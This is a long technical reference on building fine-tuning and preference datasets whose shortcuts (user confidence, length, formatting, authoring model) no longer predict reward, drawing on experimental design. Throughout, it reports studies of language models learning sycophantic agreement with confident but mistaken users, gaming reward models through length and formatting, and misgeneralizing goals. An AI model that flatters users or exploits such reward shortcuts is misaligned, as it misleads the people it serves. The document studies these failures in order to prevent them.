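# Designing Fine-Tuning Data So That Shortcuts Stop Predicting Reward

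## How a shortcut comes to predict reward

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it by training it on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples until it answers questions, follows instructions and corrects mistakes. This smaller set always contains unintended patterns. If the answers that earn reward also happen to be long or agree with the user, the model can learn length or agreement instead of the quality the developers wanted.

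Statisticians face the same problem in experiments. A farmer who spreads a new fertiliser only on the sunny field cannot tell from the harvest whether the fertiliser or the sun improved the yield. Experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing combinations of conditions so that the effect of each can be identified. Fine-tuning data can, at least in principle, be designed the same way.

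### The training methods

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides fine-tuning into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers that developers have collected for a set of prompts. Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons between answers and mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

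Reinforcement learning on prompts needs no model answers, only a way of scoring. The model writes a response to a prompt, a program or another model gives the response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. In a game, each move changes the situation in which the next move takes place. Here, as Lambert explains, the response usually has no influence on the next prompt, and one prompt, one response and one reward make a complete episode. That is convenient for anyone designing data, since the model's behaviour cannot change which prompts turn up in training. Developers also add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so the full objective is

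$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the model in training (its "policy"), $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty.

Often no program can check the answer. Developers then show two responses to the same prompt to a person, or to another model, and record which one is better. The result is a preference pair. From many such pairs they train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

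$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

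Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so this term cancels when the expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the model itself:

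$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $h_\theta(y)$ shows, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable a response has become than it was under the starting model. Each step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and the steps are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

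### A model that should check claims

Suppose a developer wants a model that confirms what users claim when the claim is true and corrects them when it is false. She collects 1,000 prompts with one claim in each, and pays a reward of 1 for the right behaviour and 0 for the wrong one. Some users write confidently ("I'm certain the Danube flows into the Black Sea") and others hesitate ("doesn't it end in the Adriatic, maybe?"). The truth of the claim is the intended feature, the property that should decide what the model does. Confidence is a shortcut: it predicts the rewarded behaviour in this data but should not decide anything. With invented numbers, the prompts might fall out like this:

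| | User confident | User hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 450 | 50 |
| Claim false | 50 | 450 |

A policy that checks every claim correctly earns 1,000 points, or 1.00 per prompt. Now take a policy that ignores the claim altogether, confirming whatever confident users write and correcting everyone who hesitates. It is right on 450 + 450 = 900 prompts and earns 0.90. (Confirming everything would earn 0.50.)

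The incentive to use the shortcut is even stronger than this suggests, because real models do not know every fact. Suppose the model can tell true claims from false ones 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the user's tone. Relying on its own knowledge then earns 0.80, while relying on tone earns 0.90. If the model combines the two, its best strategy is to follow tone whenever they disagree. That is sound inference on these prompts, but it fails later when the model encounters users who are confident and mistaken.

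The developer's hope of preventing this rests on the 100 prompts in the table's other two cells. Delete them, and both the policy that checks claims and the policy that follows confidence score a perfect 1.00 on the remaining 900. A little algebra shows how complete the tie is. Write $T = +1$ for a true claim and $-1$ for a false one, $C = +1$ for a confident user and $-1$ for a hesitant one, and let the model's tendency to confirm be

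$$s = aT + bC.$$

In the matching cells $T = C$, so $s = (a+b)T$, and the data can determine only the sum $a + b$. A model with $a=1, b=0$ behaves exactly like one with $a=0, b=1$ on all 900 prompts, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not distinguish them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference to make the general point that no one can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features, and that separating the effects of strongly but imperfectly correlated ones takes a lot of data.

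A conflict example is a prompt where the shortcut and the intended feature point to different behaviour, such as one from a confident user who is wrong or a hesitant user who is right. There $C = -T$ and $s = (a-b)T$, which supplies the missing difference. The policy that follows confidence earns no reward on any of these prompts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the same idea to game-playing agents, separating "distinguishing" levels of a game from "non-distinguishing" ones. The coefficient $b$ is also a convenient way to represent reliance, meaning how far the output changes when only the shortcut changes. A hundred conflict examples in a thousand are enough to identify $b$ in principle, but whether actual training drives it to zero depends on how learning turns correlation into reliance.

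The example carries over to preference pairs, except that a bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels out. Suppose each prompt has a confirming response ($A = +1$) and a correcting one ($A = -1$), and the reward model's score is $A(aT + bC) + cC$. The term $cC$ adds the same bonus to both responses when the prompt is confident, so the difference between their scores is $2(aT + bC)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any term that depends only on the prompt cancels in this way and also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The damage therefore comes from $bCA$, a bonus for *confirming* confident users, and not from confident users' prompts earning more on average. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that such interactions are the norm in real data, since what counts as a good response usually depends on the task.

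AI safety researchers also recognise the problem of two policies that earn the same reward in training but behave differently afterwards. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use that term for a model that keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is an agent that learned to run to the end of a game level because the coin it was meant to collect was always there during training. A highly capable system that competently pursues the wrong goal could do far more harm than one that simply fails, and its training reward would not have revealed the problem.

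### Three places where a shortcut can lie

The remedy depends on where the shortcut is. In the example, it is in the prompt and every reward is correct, so the developer can leave the scoring alone and change the mix of prompts by finding or writing more claims for the two cells that have few.

User confidence is a realistic choice of shortcut. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes/no questions and turned each into 11 matched wordings. Graders then scored replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of critical engagement. Replies to plain questions scored close to zero. Scores were higher for "I believe" than for bare statements, and higher again, by a smaller amount, for "I am convinced". The questions had no clear right answer, so the scores measure flattery and reluctance to disagree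 more than factual error.

This deference may begin before fine-tuning. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, ranging from pretrained models to released ones, on multiple-choice questions preceded by sentences such as "I think the answer might be B" or "I'm quite sure the answer is B". They ranked the sentences by how far each moved a model toward the named option. Ten comparisons between sentences, including the one between these two, came out the same way in the pretrained model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. The differences were small in the pretrained models, and later training widened them considerably in several families. In the algebra, this means $b$ does not start at zero. A prompt set that merely avoids rewarding confidence might therefore leave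 some reliance on it in place, and the developer may need data that penalises that reliance.

A shortcut can also be a property of the response. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, list length, politeness, formatting and agreement with the user as features that correlate with winning a comparison without making a response better. If winners are mostly longer than losers, collecting different prompts will probably not help much; the developer has to change the responses or how she pairs them. Agreement is also a property of the response, but whether it is warranted depends on the prompt. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices from the AI company Anthropic. When the user had made a valid factual claim, crowdworkers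 preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 14.5 percentage points. Those choices look sound, but the paper points out that a dataset with many valid claims can reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a broad link between agreement and reward. New prompts would help here, provided they contained false claims.

Shortcuts in responses can be invisible in any single example. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3, a language model with public training data, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, even though the DPO data contained no open case of this behaviour. Filtering out as many as 60,000 suspect examples had only a weak effect. The increase came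 from how the responses were paired. In half of the main data, a large model had written every preferred response and a small model every rejected one, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. When the researchers retrained on those pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, the rate fell to 0.6%. Nobody has identified which feature of the text carries the signal, so a designer cannot balance that feature directly, but she can vary which models write the preferred responses. Pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

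In the third case, the labels reward the shortcut. Suppose annotators are reluctant to side against a confident user, and mark the confirming response as better on most of the 50 prompts where a confident user is wrong. Training on those labels teaches the model to defer, and a larger batch from the same annotators would reinforce this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this fault, goal misspecification, from goal misgeneralization, and notes that one system can have both.

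*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how such a bias reaches the model. A reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses can come only from pairs that compare one kind with the other. Under light training pressure, the model then agrees with false beliefs more often if agreeing responses score higher on average. To see how common this is, the researchers took questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer, instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the best-scoring of many responses made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest. Part of the gap could reflect how well the model wrote each kind of response when instructed to, but the change in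 sycophancy suggests that the gap does affect behavior.

Evidence from the labels is more mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of annotators' choices in HH-RLHF, other things equal, though the reward model it studied also favoured truthful responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at false claims about moral and interpersonal matters. They found a preference for agreeable responses of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on the answers they receive, and a slightly negative preference in Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries compare responses. The bias therefore seems to depend a good deal on who judges and what they think their task is. Where it exists, the developer has to correct the labels or adjust the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the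 smallest adjustment that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It penalises agreement with false claims, so it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement.

The rest of this reference is about whether developers can use the theory of experimental design to choose prompts and preference pairs in which shortcuts and intended features vary independently, and whether models trained on such data rely less on the shortcuts. Separating the two is harder in real data than in the two-by-two grid, because real data contain dozens of possible shortcuts, some unknown, and a writer who makes a claim sound more confident will often change its length and vocabulary too.

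## Which shortcuts existing preference data contain

A developer who wants to balance shortcuts first needs a list of them. Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers measure features of the chosen and rejected responses in an unmodified preference dataset and check which features predict which response was chosen or how a reward model scores it.

### Length and formatting

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined length as a shortcut in three datasets: WebGPT (19,600 human comparisons of long answers), Stack (100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (40,000 synthetic dialogue pairs). Always picking the longer response identifies the preferred one 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Yet among responses to the same prompt, the scores of reward models trained on these datasets correlated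 with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

The researchers then trained language models using these reward models. On WebGPT, average responses grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared responses of similar length. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as the normally trained ones did (56% against 58% on WebGPT, 64% against 63% on RLCD), though the judges were language models that may also be biased towards longer responses.

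Singhal and colleagues also tried balancing the data by length. They discarded pairs until, at each size of length difference, the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. The correlation between reward and length fell to roughly zero on WebGPT and Stack but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy dropped on all three datasets, to 52.6% on WebGPT, which is barely above chance. It may have dropped partly because there was less data and partly because longer answers are sometimes more informative. The RLCD result is harder to explain, but the reward models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. A small number of easy pairs may therefore matter more than the overall balance.

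*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also looked for shortcuts in formatting. In about 50,000 human-judged conversations from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred responses contained bold text, against 4.5% of rejected ones. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred responses and 31.7% of rejected ones. The gap for bold text was much wider in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, at 42.8% against 16.8%.

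To test whether such gaps arise only because better models use more formatting, the researchers made 200 pairs of responses for each feature, identical except for that feature. A judge with no formatting bias should pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with emojis 86.75%.

They ran the same test on several open models, and had also counted the features in the training data for two of them. FsfairX is a reward model trained on the large mixture RLHFlow-Preference. Zephyr is a language model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with GPT-4's judgements, and its reward is the log-ratio $h_\theta$ from the DPO loss. The gap columns below give the percentage of preferred responses with the feature minus the percentage of rejected responses with it, and the other columns show how often the version with the feature won.

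| Feature | Gap in RLHFlow data (points) | FsfairX win rate | Gap in UltraFeedback data (points) | Zephyr win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.66 | 95.5% | +0.53 | 37.5% |
| List | +4.22 | 68.5% | +6.64 | 50% |
| Emoji | −0.12 | 15% | +0.08 | 26.5% |
| Exclamation mark | −0.52 | 28.5% | −1.46 | 72% |
| Link | +0.26 | 64.5% | +0.85 | 58% |
| Affirmative tone | +0.39 | 59.5% | −0.79 | 21% |

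For FsfairX, the gap in the data and the model's bias have the same direction in all six rows, but their sizes don't correspond. Lists have by far the largest gap in the data but only a moderate effect on the model, while emojis have a gap of an eighth of a point and the model prefers the version without them 85% of the time. For Zephyr, the direction matches only for links and affirmative tone. Exclamation marks are more common in the responses that lost, by Zhang and colleagues' own counts, although they describe Zephyr's biases as consistent with its data. A correlation in the data is therefore a reason to suspect that the model relies on a feature, but a fairly weak guide to how much it does.

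An experiment in the same paper suggests one reason. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback with every pair containing lists removed picked the list version 51% of the time. Adding pairs that were identical except for a list, with the list version always preferred, raised the rate to 77.5% when these pairs made up just 0.7% of the data. The same share of bold-text pairs raised the rate for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Only the format can explain the label in such a pair, so presumably all of the training signal goes to the format. These pairs would barely show up in an audit that only counted features across the dataset.

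Deleting the affected pairs works poorly when a feature is common. When Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs with bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their data, and the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds vagueness and jargon to the list of candidate shortcuts. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents a bias in reward models against African American Language, which makes dialect another factor to balance.

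### Wanted and unwanted features in one regression

Counting features one at a time cannot show whether, say, eloquence matters once harmlessness is taken into account. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo tag the responses in all 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were the qualities that the dataset is meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, they call "spoiler" features. They then fitted

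$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $r(t_i)$ is the reward for a response in pair $i$, $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the response has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two responses in the pair share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other tagged features stay the same.

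The open-source project OpenAssistant released one reward model trained without HH-RLHF and a later one trained with it, so the researchers could compare the two models' imprints. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale that runs from about −8 to 6 in the later model. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so in this case training on preference data weakened a shortcut the model already had but did not remove it.

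The later model still ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label, even though it had trained on them. Noisy labels are a likely cause. GPT-4 Turbo's tags agreed with the human choice 86% of the time on pairs that both reward models ranked as the humans had, but only 34% of the time on pairs that both ranked the other way. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may also share some biases.

Regression cannot separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together, so Revel and colleagues drop any feature when the others explain more than 80% of its variation. They also propose publishing feature tags with preference labels, so that developers can balance the spoiler features across the qualities they want to teach.

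### Memorised exceptions

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, asked which pairs a reward model can rank only after training on them. They used two datasets of conversations in which the users themselves rated the responses: PRISM, with 57,900 pairs, and an English-language part of Community Alignment, with 137,000. On each they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. The counterfactual memorization of a pair is

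$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_w \succ y_l)\mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_w \succ y_l)\mid \text{pair held out}\big],$$

the difference that training on the pair makes to the probability the model gives to the human's choice. The researchers then tagged each response for 84 features, added what the datasets record about users and models, and trained a small neural network to predict these quantities. A standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, Shapley values, gave each feature's contribution.

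On held-out pairs, the reward models did well when the person had chosen the longer and more complex response and poorly when the person had chosen the shorter one. They ranked pairs of the second kind much better when those pairs were in the training data. Similarly, the models generalised easily to pairs where people preferred a response that did what the user asked, but had to memorise pairs where people preferred a refusal.

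This suggests that a large model could learn the 100 conflict examples in the table of claims as special cases and still follow confidence everywhere else. The danger is probably smaller in normal training than the study suggests, because the researchers deliberately trained for three passes over the data when one gave the best held-out accuracy. They used small models, with 1 billion parameters, though a reduced rerun with 3 billion led to the same conclusions. They describe their results as associations, not causes.

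### Shortcuts created by the way the data was assembled

The strongest predictor of memorization in PRISM was which model had written each response. Its average contribution was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for length and complexity and 0.03 for sycophancy. PRISM draws its opening responses from 21 language models, and people like some of them much more than others. The reward models were not given the language models' names, but evidently learned their styles. They did badly on held-out pairs in which a person had rejected a response from a generally popular model.

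Model identity is a reasonable guess at quality because better models write better responses. It is still a shortcut, since the user's needs do not depend on who wrote the text. PRISM contains this shortcut only because it was designed to compare models with each other. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all four responses to each prompt, so nobody could learn a preference between models from it. A developer who wants several models for variety could instead have each of them write both responses to some prompts. Such pairs are harder to learn from, and in PRISM the reward models fitted them noticeably less well. The OLMo 3 experiments, in which reversing large-model and small-model responses nearly eliminated a sycophantic habit, suggest that this difficulty is sometimes worth accepting.

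Community Alignment has its own artefact. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less education. Education and recruitment wave overlap too heavily to tell from the data which one matters. Recruiting every group in every wave would have avoided the problem at little cost.

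Assembling preference data better would not remove every bias towards particular models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favour the styles of Llama, Qwen and Gemma because these families are heavily represented in public preference data. But *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that they also lean slightly towards text from the language model they were built on, even when reward models are grouped by training data. Complete answers tend to be longer whoever writes them, so separating length from completeness requires writing or selecting unusual responses.

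### What random assignment would require

These artefacts are instances of a more general problem, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe in terms of medical trials. The treatment is a prompt with its two responses, and the outcome is the rater's choice. In a trial, comparing outcomes reveals a treatment's effect only if the patients who receive it are otherwise similar, in relevant ways, to those who do not.

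Most preference data fails this test because the same user writes the question and chooses between the answers. In Community Alignment, for example, users received a ready-made opening prompt only about 2% of the time. Suppose medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that jargon is good in medical answers, when it is good only for experts. In PRISM, users' ratings also affect which responses they see later, because only the model a user rated highest in the first exchange continues the conversation.

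Assigning prompts to raters at random would break the link between who asks and who judges. The second requirement is overlap, meaning that every kind of rater must have some chance of seeing every combination of treatments. That is hopeless for exact texts, since most appear only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore ask for it at the level of features:

$$0 < P\big(Z_X = z_X,\; Z_T = z_T,\; Z'_T = z'_T \mid C = c\big) < 1,$$

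for every combination of prompt features $z_X$, features of the two responses $z_T$ and $z'_T$, and kind of rater $c$. This helps only if the features include everything that affects the choice.

One experiment tested what happens when training data contain few conflict pairs, in which one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. It used UltraFeedback to build training sets in which a response's truthfulness and instruction-following scores correlated at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind as the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, while accuracy on conflict pairs fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A normal held-out test would have missed most of this drop. In the full dataset, the correlation is 0.63.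 If the score differences follow a normal distribution, the share of conflict pairs at correlation $\rho$ is $\tfrac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 50% at zero, about 28% at 0.63 and 14% at 0.9.

A second experiment used HH-RLHF, where some raters wrote ordinary requests and judged helpfulness while others tried to provoke harmful answers and judged harmlessness. The researchers added synthetic labels for the missing combinations so they could vary how often the prompt type matched the rater's goal. When it always matched, as in the original data, a standard reward model scored 64.1% on matching cases and 54.9% on mismatched ones. When the two were independent, it scored 60.9% and 60.0%. An architecture designed to ignore prompt type raised accuracy on mismatched cases from 55.9% to 58.9% when they made up a tenth of the training data. It did not help when training included no mismatched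 cases, so better modelling seems unable to make up for their absence.

Randomisation can show what raters prefer but not what they ought to prefer. If people choose bold text because it is bold, a perfect experiment will confirm that, and the developer will still have to decide that bold text should not count.

### Features that nobody measured

An audit finds only the features someone has thought to measure, and Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to find spoiler features. One response is to automate the search. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into a small number of active features, and then describe those features in words. Across seven datasets, a few readable features accounted for most of the predictable part of people's choices.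 The method also distinguishes the preferences a dataset could reveal from those raters actually express. If the two responses in every pair have the same length, for instance, the choices contain no information about whether raters prefer longer responses.

That is encouraging for a designer, who can balance ten factors much more easily than a thousand. The lists may not be stable, though. Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the method and had difficulty reproducing the published features. Many of the features they found overlapped so much that the descriptions were almost identical.

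*UNMASK* (2026) describes another automated search, which identified length, formatting and refusal language as shortcuts in RewardBench 2 without being told to look for them. On the subset that tests precise instruction-following, none of the search's 95 candidate features was significant. That subset may have no surface shortcuts, or it may have some that the search could not express.

An audit can miss the effect of a feature on the list if that effect depends on another feature. Each of the 1,000 claims in the earlier example can be turned into a correctly labelled preference pair, with one response confirming the claim and the other correcting it. The confirming response wins in 500 of the 1,000 pairs, so an audit that records only agreement will find no bias. But the confirming response wins 90% of the time when the user sounds confident and 10% when the user sounds hesitant. The low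 score for sycophancy in PRISM and Community Alignment may be misleading for the same reason, because the tags recorded whether a response supported the user's framing but not whether the user was right.

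## What factorial designs and orthogonal arrays guarantee

A developer with a list of suspected shortcuts can try to write prompts in which none of them predicts the rewarded behaviour. Checking them one at a time is not enough, as the hidden link between confidence and agreement showed. Agricultural researchers faced the same problem about a century ago, and she can use their methods to work out which combinations of features to write and how many she needs.

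A statistician running a field trial chooses the treatments and later draws conclusions from the harvest. In fine-tuning, the developer already knows which behaviour deserves reward, but the training process determines which rule the model learns. The developer therefore wants a set of prompts on which any rule that ignores whether the claim is true earns no more reward than guessing.

### Why not one factor at a time

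Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, rejected the usual advice of the 1920s to ask nature one question at a time. He called it wholly mistaken and wrote that nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". His colleague Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, gave an example of what goes wrong when factors are studied separately. One researcher looks for the best variety of a new crop, while another tests fertilisers on whichever variety seems best at the start. Three years later the first researcher announces a better variety, and nobody knows whether the fertiliser results apply to it.

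Growing every variety with every level of fertiliser avoids the problem. This is a factorial design with two factors, variety and fertiliser, and its runs cover all combinations of their levels. If the fertiliser works equally well on all varieties, the researchers can use every plot to compare both varieties and fertiliser levels. If it works better on some varieties than on others, they can see that from the results.

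Yates illustrates this with a trial on peas. Six plots with neither nitrogen nor potash yielded 317.3 pounds in total, six with nitrogen 365.1, six with potash 307.5, and six with both 327.1. Nitrogen therefore added 47.8 pounds on its own but only 19.6 when the soil also received potash. Its main effect is the average of the two, 33.7. The interaction is half the difference between them, −14.1, and measures how far the effect of one factor depends on the other. A researcher who had given potash to every plot and then tested nitrogen would have concluded that nitrogen hardly mattered. (The interaction was not statistically significant, so Yates recommends the average as the best estimate.)

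The corresponding mistake in fine-tuning is to start from a plain prompt, such as a short message from a hesitant novice, and add confident versions with true and false claims while keeping everything else the same. The model then gets no reward for following confidence, but the prompts cover only short messages from novices. Walker (1938), in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, argued that varying the other factors during an experiment gives its conclusion a wider inductive basis than holding them constant. It seems reasonable to expect the same of a trained model, though that is an empirical question.

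Factorial designs also help a developer measure a model's reliance on shortcuts. Suppose she wants to know how seven features affect a model's tendency to confirm, and each measurement has variance $\sigma^2$. Changing one feature at a time from a baseline takes eight prompts, and each estimated effect is the difference between two measurements, so its variance is $2\sigma^2$. With eight well-chosen combinations of features, every estimate uses all eight measurements, and the variance falls to $\sigma^2/2$. Changing one feature at a time can still be the quicker way to improve a system when effects are additive and measurements are precise, but a developer who suspects that shortcuts work in combination can't assume additivity.

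### Eight prompts for seven factors

A full factorial design becomes too large as factors are added. Seven two-level factors have $2^7 = 128$ combinations, and 50 have about $10^{15}$. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) explains how to choose a useful fraction of these combinations.

Suppose the developer wants to vary whether the claim is true or false ($T$), along with six nuisance features, which should not decide the model's behaviour. The user is confident or hesitant ($C$), claims expertise or doesn't ($E$), writes a long or short message ($L$), is polite or curt ($P$), writes formally or casually ($F$), and puts the claim at the start or end ($Q$). In each case the first level is coded $+1$ and the second $-1$.

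Box and Hunter's method begins with all eight combinations of three factors, here $C$, $E$ and $L$. The products of these columns then supply the settings of the other four:

| Run | $C$ | $E$ | $L$ | $T=CE$ | $P=CL$ | $F=EL$ | $Q=CEL$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
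| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |

In run 1, a hesitant user who claims no expertise makes a true claim at the end of a short, polite, formal message. The developer can write one prompt or a thousand for each run.

Any two columns contain each of the four combinations of signs exactly twice, so true claims come from confident users as often as from hesitant ones. The other five nuisance features are balanced in the same way. A policy that confirms whatever confident users write is right on four runs out of eight, compared with 90% of the prompts in the original, unbalanced set.

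But the truth column is also the product of the confidence and expertise columns, so a claim in this array is false exactly when the user is confident but not expert, or expert but not confident. A model that corrects those users and confirms everyone else earns full reward without checking any claims. In design terminology, $T$ is aliased with $CE$, and also with $PF$ and $LQ$. Moving truth to another column doesn't help, because each of the seven columns is aliased with three pairs of other columns.

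A network can do nearly as well as the "one or the other but not both" rule with a much simpler one that only adds up cues and applies a cut-off. The number of nuisance features at plus, out of six, is two in runs 1, 4 and 5, three in runs 2, 3, 6 and 7, and six in run 8. A model that confirms when this number is two or lower is right on seven of the eight runs.

The balance rules out a perfect score for rules of this kind. Suppose the rule's output is $f = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, where the $x_j$ are the nuisance features, and the model confirms when $f$ is positive. The rule is right on all eight runs only if $Tf$ is positive on every one. But $T$ is uncorrelated with every $x_j$ and takes each sign four times, so $Tf$ sums to zero over the runs. The rule must therefore be wrong on at least one run, and in this array some choice of $b$ and the weights $w_j$ makes it wrong on exactly one.

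### Folding the array over

The standard fix is to add eight more runs with every sign reversed. Run 9 reverses run 1, so it is a false claim at the start of a long, curt, casual message from a confident self-described expert. Reversing two signs leaves their product unchanged, so in the new runs $T$ flips but $CE$ does not. The rule based on confidence and expertise is therefore correct on all eight original runs and wrong on all eight new ones.

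| Rule that ignores the claim | Right in 8 runs | Right in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm confident users | 4 | 8 |
| Confirm when confidence and expertise match | 8 | 8 |
| Confirm when at most two nuisance features are at plus | 7 | 10 |
| Confirm when one or all three of $E$, $L$, $P$ are at plus | 8 | 16 |

Box and Hunter give the general principle that repeating a fraction with all signs reversed breaks every alias between single factors and pairs. Stallrich, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Powerful Foldover Designs*, express it through the alias matrix. Suppose an experimenter fits a model with single-factor effects $\beta_1$ only, although pairs of factors also have effects $\beta_2$. The estimates are then off by

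$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_1\big] - \beta_1 = A\beta_2, \qquad A = (X_1^\top X_1)^{-1}X_1^\top X_2,$$

where $X_1$ holds a column of ones and the single-factor columns, and $X_2$ holds the products of pairs. In the eight-run array, the row of $A$ for truth has a 1 under $CE$, $PF$ and $LQ$. After folding, the contributions from the two halves cancel and every single-factor row is zero, whatever the interactions happen to be. Stallrich and colleagues wanted that protection for an experiment on making ethylene, in which they could afford 20 runs for eight process settings and didn't know beforehand which interactions mattered.

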